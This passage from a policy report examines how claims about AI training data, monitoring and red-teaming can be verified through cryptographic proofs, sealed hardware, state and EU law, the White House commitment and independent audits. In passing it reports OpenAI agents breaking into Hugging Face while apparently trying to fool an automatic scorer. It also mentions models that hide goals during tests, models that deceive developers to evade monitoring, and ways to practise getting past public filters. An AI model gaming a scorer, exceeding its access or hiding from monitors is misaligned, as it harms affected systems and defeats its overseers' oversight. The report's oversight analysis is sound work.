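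For stages that look suspicious, the checker repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and compares the weights, allowing for small differences between machines. The other checks add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a model with 124 million parameters, and found the memory effect in public models with up to a billion parameters.

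These checks are weakest against undeclared data. The memory test can't detect it, because the checker doesn't know what to test for. Repeating a stage of training can, and this exposed an addition of just 5% from a different source. But the checker has to pick the right stage, and a developer that added a modest amount of data in only a few places would probably escape detection. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet find planted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates the data during training, so nobody can hash it beforehand. The checker also has to see the data and the weights, which developers are reluctant to allow.

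*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a newer system that does something similar for fine-tuning on a customer's data. The company doing the training seals a record of every step before an auditor chooses which steps to replay. In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, Xia, Xu and Wang reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit. Exact replay is an improvement because it leaves no margin of error that could hide a small change.

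An auditor who checks only some steps may still miss the false ones. Checking ten random steps in a 200-step run catches a single false step 5% of the time, and at least one of ten false steps 41% of the time. The researchers tried to improve these odds by concentrating on steps with unusual reported figures. Compared with purely random checks, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of tampering with the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), but increased it by 38% when the cheating consisted of skipped steps that looked normal. The researchers also set the number of checks in these comparisons using knowledge of where the cheating was, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

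Xia and colleagues do not cover harmful data that was in the committed dataset from the start. Replaying the training would correctly confirm that the company had used that data.

### Tests in sealed hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip encrypts the memory the program uses. It also signs a hash of the software with a key that depends on secrets built in at the factory, so an outsider can check which software produced a result.

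*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this to safety tests. The auditor sends an encrypted test into the sealed area, and the developer sends an encrypted model. The program there runs the test, and the hardware signs the score together with hashes of the model and the test. The signed record goes into a public log. When the developer later offers the model to users, also from sealed hardware, the program loads only a model with the right hash, and each answer comes with a signed link to the test score. Users can then confirm that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested.

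Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips AI companies use. They put its cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but this appears to be the figure for an ordinary processor with no sealing. Their results list prices of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the prototype and $0.12 for a graphics chip, a ratio of about 48. They expected sealed graphics chips to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

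The overhead has since fallen much further. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) reports less than 11% for common operations on an Nvidia H100, with signed statements that cover training and the integrity of datasets as well as use. The largest model known to have been run this way seems to be GLM-5.1, with about 744 billion parameters. Tinfoil (2026), which sells sealed computing, reports that the policy group Pour Demain ran it across eight chips with tools for examining its internals, at an overhead of 33–38%.

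Schnabl and colleagues' scheme also lets a developer have a compressed model tested and deploy the full-precision version, provided users accept the first as a good approximation of the second. The compressed Llama model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the full-precision version. The approximation may be good enough for general knowledge, but it is a poor assumption for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

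Hardware can also sign a statement that a safeguard ran. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put the code for a publicly available safety filter into sealed hardware, so that each of an agent's answers could carry proof that it had gone through the filter. Answers took about 34% longer on average. The server cost 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one, but still only $0.19 an hour.

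The model behind the agent and the safety classifier ran elsewhere, so the signature covers the code that called them, not the models. The classifier caught only 54% of the unsafe material in the test. Because the filter has to be public, a dishonest developer can practise getting past it. Jin and colleagues rightly warn that their proof "should not yet be interpreted or advertised as proof of safety".

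All of this depends on the chip's secret keys staying secret. SecurityWeek reported that researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology had extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD systems by placing a device between the processor and its memory. An attacker could also use the stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's protections. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which helps protect against distant hackers but much less against a developer forging a proof in its own data centre.

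### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The developer commits to its model's weights and writes the model's calculation as a very large set of equations. The developer then answers random challenges about the equations, and would almost certainly fail one if any equation were false. The checker learns that the committed model produced the result, but nothing else about the weights.

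Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but making one is slow. Proving that a 13-billion-parameter model processed one text of 2,048 tokens takes almost 15 minutes, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). Proofs about a model's output are getting faster, though. The paper lists a vendor's system that handles a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second.

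Training is harder to prove, because the proof has to cover every step. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves the steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small addition to the model. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving ten thousand steps would take two to four weeks. At the same ratio, a three-month pretraining run would take about 250 years to prove on the same hardware. This extrapolation is crude, but it explains why nobody is trying to prove a full pretraining run.

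*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves training out of the proof, which avoids the computation needed to prove how a model was trained. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves what score the committed model gets on it. The proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times are sums of separate measurements of the model's parts on artificial inputs, so a complete proof could take longer.

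They call their method a "proof of training", which could easily mislead someone checking a promise about data, because it proves only a test score, not where the model's knowledge came from. It could still help check a promise to filter training data. An auditor could write new questions on dangerous biology after the developer had committed to its model, and the developer could then prove that the model did no better than guessing, without giving anyone access to it.

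An older system, ZKAudit, is better suited to checking promises about data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that the developer commits to both the dataset and the weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then request the result of any calculation on the hidden data. For example, they could get a trustworthy count of the documents that an agreed classifier flags without reading the documents. But proving each training step took 328 seconds for an image model with 3.5 million parameters, according to Liang and colleagues.

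| Method | What it proves | What it relies on | Reported cost | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | The data has not changed since the commitment | A sound hash function | One pass over the data | Not limited by model size |
| Proof of training data | The declared data probably produced the weights | A checker who can see the data and weights | 1.3% of training, plus any repeated stages | 1 billion parameters |
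| Exact replay of fine-tuning | The chosen steps match the sealed record | The same access, and exactly repeatable computing | Depends on how many steps the auditor replays | 14 billion |
| Sealed hardware | This software gave this result with this model | The chip's maker and its secret keys | From under 11% extra to about 48 times | About 744 billion |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an output or score | The committed model gave this result | Cryptographic assumptions | Up to 15 minutes for one text | 31 billion |
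| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | Each step used the committed data and weights | Cryptographic assumptions | About 1,000 times the step itself | 13 billion |

### What no such proof settles

Even a perfect proof that every document went through a filter would not show whether the filter screened for the right things. If the developer defined "hazardous" too narrowly, the proof would show only that the filter screened every document using that narrow definition.

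A proof about one dataset also doesn't rule out training on another. A developer could prove that it pretrained on filtered data and then fine-tune the model on something else. A proof of fine-tuning takes the original model as given, so it doesn't show what that model was trained on. To exclude undeclared data, a proof would have to cover every step from the random starting weights to the released model.

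The deployed model may also differ from the tested one, unless something links the two. A hash of the weights helps but isn't enough. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share weights, so their hashes would be identical even though one product blocks requests that the other allows. A useful signature would also have to cover the filters and instructions around the model.

Sealed hardware doesn't make a weak test stronger. The signature guarantees only that nobody altered the record, so Seth and Sankarapu's objection about models that hide a goal during tests applies just as much here.

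### Whether developers use these methods

No large developer appears to use any of these methods today to prove a safety claim about its most capable model. Google has come closest. On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight model, in sealed hardware. The research institute AVERI tested the model with secret questions from MLCommons, an organisation that produces AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used secret questions of its own. Neither tester could see Google's weights, and the set-up was meant to keep Google from seeing the questions, which might otherwise have leaked into the training data of later models.

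*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges gaps in its pilot with Google. Outsiders couldn't inspect all of Google's code, because rewriting the proprietary parts would have taken too much work, and AVERI accepted this. They also couldn't fully rebuild the system software to confirm its hash. Google's own services signed and checked the report on what the hardware was running. The security of a sealed chip depends on the cloud provider and the chip's maker not working together against the user, and in this pilot the cloud provider also owned the model. The testers therefore still had to trust Google to some extent. The pilot protected the secrecy of a test and didn't prove anything about how Google had trained the model.

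Anthropic took part in an earlier trial with the UK institute in 2024. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and part of a public biology dataset. Trask and colleagues put the sample at five rows. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out a design for running Anthropic's models in sealed hardware, but the aim is to keep users' data and the model's weights confidential. Google Cloud (2026) announced that Apple's private AI service now runs partly on sealed hardware at Google, again for privacy. The technology is evidently ready for commercial use, so immature hardware does not fully explain the lack of safety proofs.

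Trask and colleagues think the main obstacle is now the human work of legal agreements and code review. Some technical limits remain. The Google pilot used a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Google's own AI chips (TPUs) had no sealed mode as of an October 2025 workshop.

A hash commitment needs none of this equipment. Any developer could publish the root hash of its training data before its next run, at almost no cost and without revealing any documents. The hash alone would prove very little, but a developer that doesn't publish it before training can't convincingly make up for that later, when an auditor or a court asks what was in the data.

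## Laws and audits that require evidence

California, New York and the EU have given some legal force to what developers promise. California's law has applied since January 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws produce a fair amount of evidence about oversight and red-teaming, but only the EU requires much about training data. California considered compulsory audits but dropped them. Six companies have since promised the White House to hire auditors, but that promise is not legally binding.

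### California's SB 53

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety policy and "comply with" it, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. AGORA's full text of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model, or started to, with over 10^26 computing operations. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

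The policy must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing of those safeguards, and the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. The list does not include training data or explicitly mention red-teaming.

The state sets the subjects but lets the company choose the wording, so the company can lower its legal risk by writing "may" instead of "will". SB 53 discourages this only through publicity, by requiring the company to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. No official has to accept the justification, but even a poor one would be an improvement on the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, for which Stelling and colleagues found none.

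The law also creates records:

- With each new model, a large developer publishes summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public cannot request these summaries.
- It reports critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger.
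- If it redacts a published document, it describes and justifies the redaction and keeps the original for five years.

The five-year rule could be valuable because the state's lawyers can still ask for red-team results in a later lawsuit if a company withholds them as trade secrets. A materially false statement about compliance is also a violation, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith. The ban on false statements isn't limited to official documents, so it could cover a blog post or an interview.

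The duty to report incidents is narrow. It covers incidents that involve death or injury, or harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI could plausibly argue that it did not have to report the most serious AI incident of the year, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, because the agents injured nobody and seem to have been trying mainly to fool an automatic scorer.

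The law's definition of catastrophic risk also weakens its regulation of training data, because it excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. Most of the papers a biology filter would remove are public, so a company could argue that training on them creates no catastrophic risk under the law. The state could answer that a model that combines twenty papers into a working procedure has produced information that wasn't publicly available.

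Employees may be a better source of evidence than the documents. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger to the Attorney General. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored its staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in. Outsiders would not have learned that from a published policy. It is unclear whether SB 53 also protects employees with no formal role in managing risk, such as an engineer who maintains a data filter.

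An earlier draft of California's SB 53 required annual audits by independent third parties, according to a summary by the bill tracker LegiPlex, but the enacted law does not. An analysis for the California Legislature described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency. That description is fair, because the state will receive many documents but has no routine way to check them against what happened.

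### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law was originally tougher but was amended to be closer to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Its text, from the New York State Senate, repeats California's main requirement that a large developer "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold. The amendment also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what they were, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

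New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), while California usually allows 15 days. Developers must also register with New York by 1 January 2027.

New York could also make its duties more specific over time. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services has the power to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. If that power extends far enough, the office might standardise how companies report red-team results, for example. Hochul has suggested that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch".

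The office is new, though, and got its first full-time employee only in September, according to Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The state's Attorney General added an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A small staff can check whether a company has published a policy and met its reporting deadlines, but checking a data filter takes specialists and access to the data.

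States could make up for some of this by sharing the safety reports they receive. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange these confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Sharing would become more useful in 2027, when Illinois's own law, SB 315, starts to apply.

### The EU's code of practice

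The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that hasn't signed still has to show the Commission that it meets these duties by other means.

The Commission's list of signatories to the code in August 2025 included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

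Signatories give their safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They also submit a report on each model, normally before releasing it. On the three practices, the code calls for the following:

- **Training data:** The company describes in general terms how it trained the model and on what data. It also describes the safeguards it used and their limitations. The code gives filtering of training data as one example of a safeguard, so a company that relies on filtering has to explain it, but a company can choose other safeguards instead.
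- **Oversight:** Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The code mentions methods for making a model's written reasoning transparent, but only as an example of an emerging safeguard.
- **Red-teaming:** Safeguards have to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning. Independent outsiders must normally evaluate the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

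For each relevant evaluation, the report also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of test inputs and model outputs, which let the AI Office see some of the evidence behind a score. But if one output in 20 is alarming, five samples have only about a 23% chance of including one, so the AI Office would do well to ask for more.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

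The fines are for violating the Act, so a company that breaks a promise in the code isn't automatically fined. Companies also give their evidence mainly to the regulator, and publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. The Act separately requires a public summary of training content, which is aimed mostly at copyright.

### The White House's Joint Commitment

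On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page agreement with President Trump. It goes by two names, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety policies, did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments:

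1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

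The requirements focus mainly on monitoring. They don't mention training data or red-teaming by name, although an auditor could reasonably examine both when assessing the controls.

The agreement had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they set. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

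The deadline for hiring an auditor comes a month before the deadline for the standards, so an auditor hired in December may have no standards to audit against until the end of January. The company might ask the auditor to help write them in the meantime, and the auditor would be judging its own work.

The agreement sets no date for finishing an audit, so the companies could all hire an auditor by December 31, as promised, and still have no findings a year later. Any findings would go to the board, with no stated duty to publish them. The agreement creates no new legal requirements, and the White House announced no way to enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

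The agreement is stronger than those gaps suggest. Each company has agreed to hire an auditor by a set deadline, and on 1 January anyone can ask it for the auditor's name. Few of the promises in safety policies are that easy to check. Six competitors also accepted the same terms at the same time, which partly answers the complaint that a careful company only puts itself at a disadvantage. The signatories left open turning the measures into law later, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the agreement "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step that leaves questions open.

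SB 53 might give it some indirect force. If a signatory falsely told the public that an independent auditor had checked its controls against catastrophic risk, California could probably treat this as a misleading statement.

Some critics want legal duties instead. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said only liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the risks, as Duball reported. Congress is at an impasse and Trump opposes legislation, so these changes are unlikely to happen soon at the federal level.

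Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the agreement doesn't define who may do an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit if the rules favoured accredited firms. The objection is still correct, because neither the four commitments nor the December deadlines include those definitions. It is less clear that accreditation is the right remedy, because a firm can have decades of experience checking security procedures and know little about how to test a model for deceptive behaviour.

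Two weeks before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued in Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers can find flaws but "can't change companies' behavior" without other measures, such as standards for measurement, ways to tell outsiders about a failed check, and a duty to fix what the testers find. The agreement covers fixing problems, through the board, but does not cover telling outsiders about them.

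The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that OpenAI supports, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have also discussed a standards body that would test models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision.

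### What a real audit would examine

In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that an independent party check whether a company follows its own safety policy. The company has to decide who does the review, what the reviewers may see, how they judge compliance, what becomes public, how the findings affect development, and when the review happens. For each question, they outline minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive options. They acknowledge that reviews cost money and can leak secrets or damage the company's reputation, but think practices from other industries would reduce these problems. The White House deadlines set when each company hires someone and leave most of the other questions to the company.

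A compliance review shows whether a company did what it said. Finding out whether the practice works takes more than a compliance review, and depends on how much access the auditor has. Brundage and colleagues proposed a set of assurance levels in 2026. An auditor hired in December could finish an audit at the lowest level by spring, but checking a data filter requires at least the next level up.

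Security auditors distinguish between a Type 1 report, which covers whether a company's controls were suitably designed on a particular day, and a Type 2 report, which also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. A company that says it "passed an audit" of its monitoring should specify which kind it means. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, could have looked well designed in June 2026, but a Type 1 report would not have covered whether it worked over time.

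**For training data**, an auditor would start with the company's definition of a hazard, the classifier's cut-off score and the log of removed documents. The auditor would then read random samples from both sides of the cut-off, paying most attention to documents that scored just below it, where a reasonably good classifier makes most of its mistakes. The auditor should also ask for a list of everything the filter failed to process. METR learned of such a gap in Anthropic's scan of its training environments only because the company disclosed it. The auditor also has to confirm that the training run used the filtered files and not an earlier copy.

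To check monitoring, auditors can examine the alerts, how long staff took to respond and the reasons they gave for closing each one. If an auditor reviews 60 randomly chosen alerts that staff dismissed and agrees with every dismissal, the share of wrong dismissals is probably below 5%.

But reviewing alerts can't reveal activity that nobody monitored. OpenAI's monitoring of its agents' reasoning did not cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, so a sample of its monitoring logs could have looked fine. Financial auditors deal with this problem by starting from a separate record. To look for unrecorded debts, for example, they trace payments made after the end of the year back to the accounts. Similarly, an auditor of an AI company could pick 60 jobs at random from a list of every job that ran on the company's chips and ask for the monitoring record of each. If 5% of jobs had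 no monitoring, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

**For red-teaming**, the auditor needs every report, including those of successful attacks. Suppose a company commissions five exercises, and each has an even chance of finding a universal jailbreak. There is a 97% chance that at least one of the five finds nothing, and the company could publish only that report without saying anything false. An auditor can check that no reports are missing by comparing them with the company's contracts and payments to testers.

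The auditor should then follow a few successful attacks through to the repair, checking when the company learned of each attack, when it retrained the model or classifier, and whether a reworded version of the attack still works. Trying a reworded version is also a modest test of adversarial training, for which no regulator currently requires specific evidence.

### Who pays the auditor

Auditors who depend on a client for income have a reason not to upset it. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Enron collapsed the following year after years of misleading accounts that Andersen had approved. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the American listed companies they audit. The company still pays its auditor, but the act gave independent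 board members the job of hiring the auditor and created a public body to inspect auditors.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with a bigger change in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment.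 Pollution is also much easier to measure again than a model's hidden goals.

AI companies could copy most of this. The signatories could pay into a common fund, and a standards body could randomly assign the auditors and repeat a sample of their tests. The signatories could set up the fund now, but random assignment would probably have to wait because there are few qualified evaluators.

Auditors can depend on AI companies for access as well as money. METR took no payment for its inquiry at OpenAI but still depended on the company for future invitations. An auditor with a legal right of access would not need an invitation. In the EU, the Commission has that right, and the experts it appoints can use it. For the White House audits, each company will choose its own auditor and negotiate what that auditor may see.

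### Who sees which evidence

The table shows what each instrument calls for on each practice. The EU rows list what signatories of the code must provide, and the White House rows list promises that nobody can enforce.

| Practice | Instrument | Evidence | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | SB 53 and RAISE Act | None specified | Nobody, unless the company's own policy covers it |
| Training data | EU code and AI Act | General description of the data, and of filtering if the company uses it as a safeguard; summary of training content | AI Office; the public sees the summary of content |
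| Training data | White House agreement | None specified | Nobody, unless the auditor asks |
| Oversight and monitoring | SB 53 | Policy on risks from internal use; summaries of assessments; reports of critical incidents | The public sees the policy; the Office of Emergency Services sees the rest |
| Oversight and monitoring | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | The public sees the framework; the state receives the reports |
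| Oversight and monitoring | EU code | Assessment of loss of control; safeguards and their limitations; serious incidents | AI Office |
| Oversight and monitoring | White House agreement | Auditor's assessment of whether the controls work | Board committee |
| Red-teaming | SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments and of outsiders' involvement | The public, with redactions |
| Red-teaming | EU code | Evaluation results, at least five samples from each, and outside evaluators' reports | AI Office |
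| Red-teaming | White House agreement | None specified, though the auditor may examine it | Board committee |
| Adversarial training | All four | None specified, though under the EU code safeguards must withstand attacks | AI Office, if the company reports it as a safeguard |
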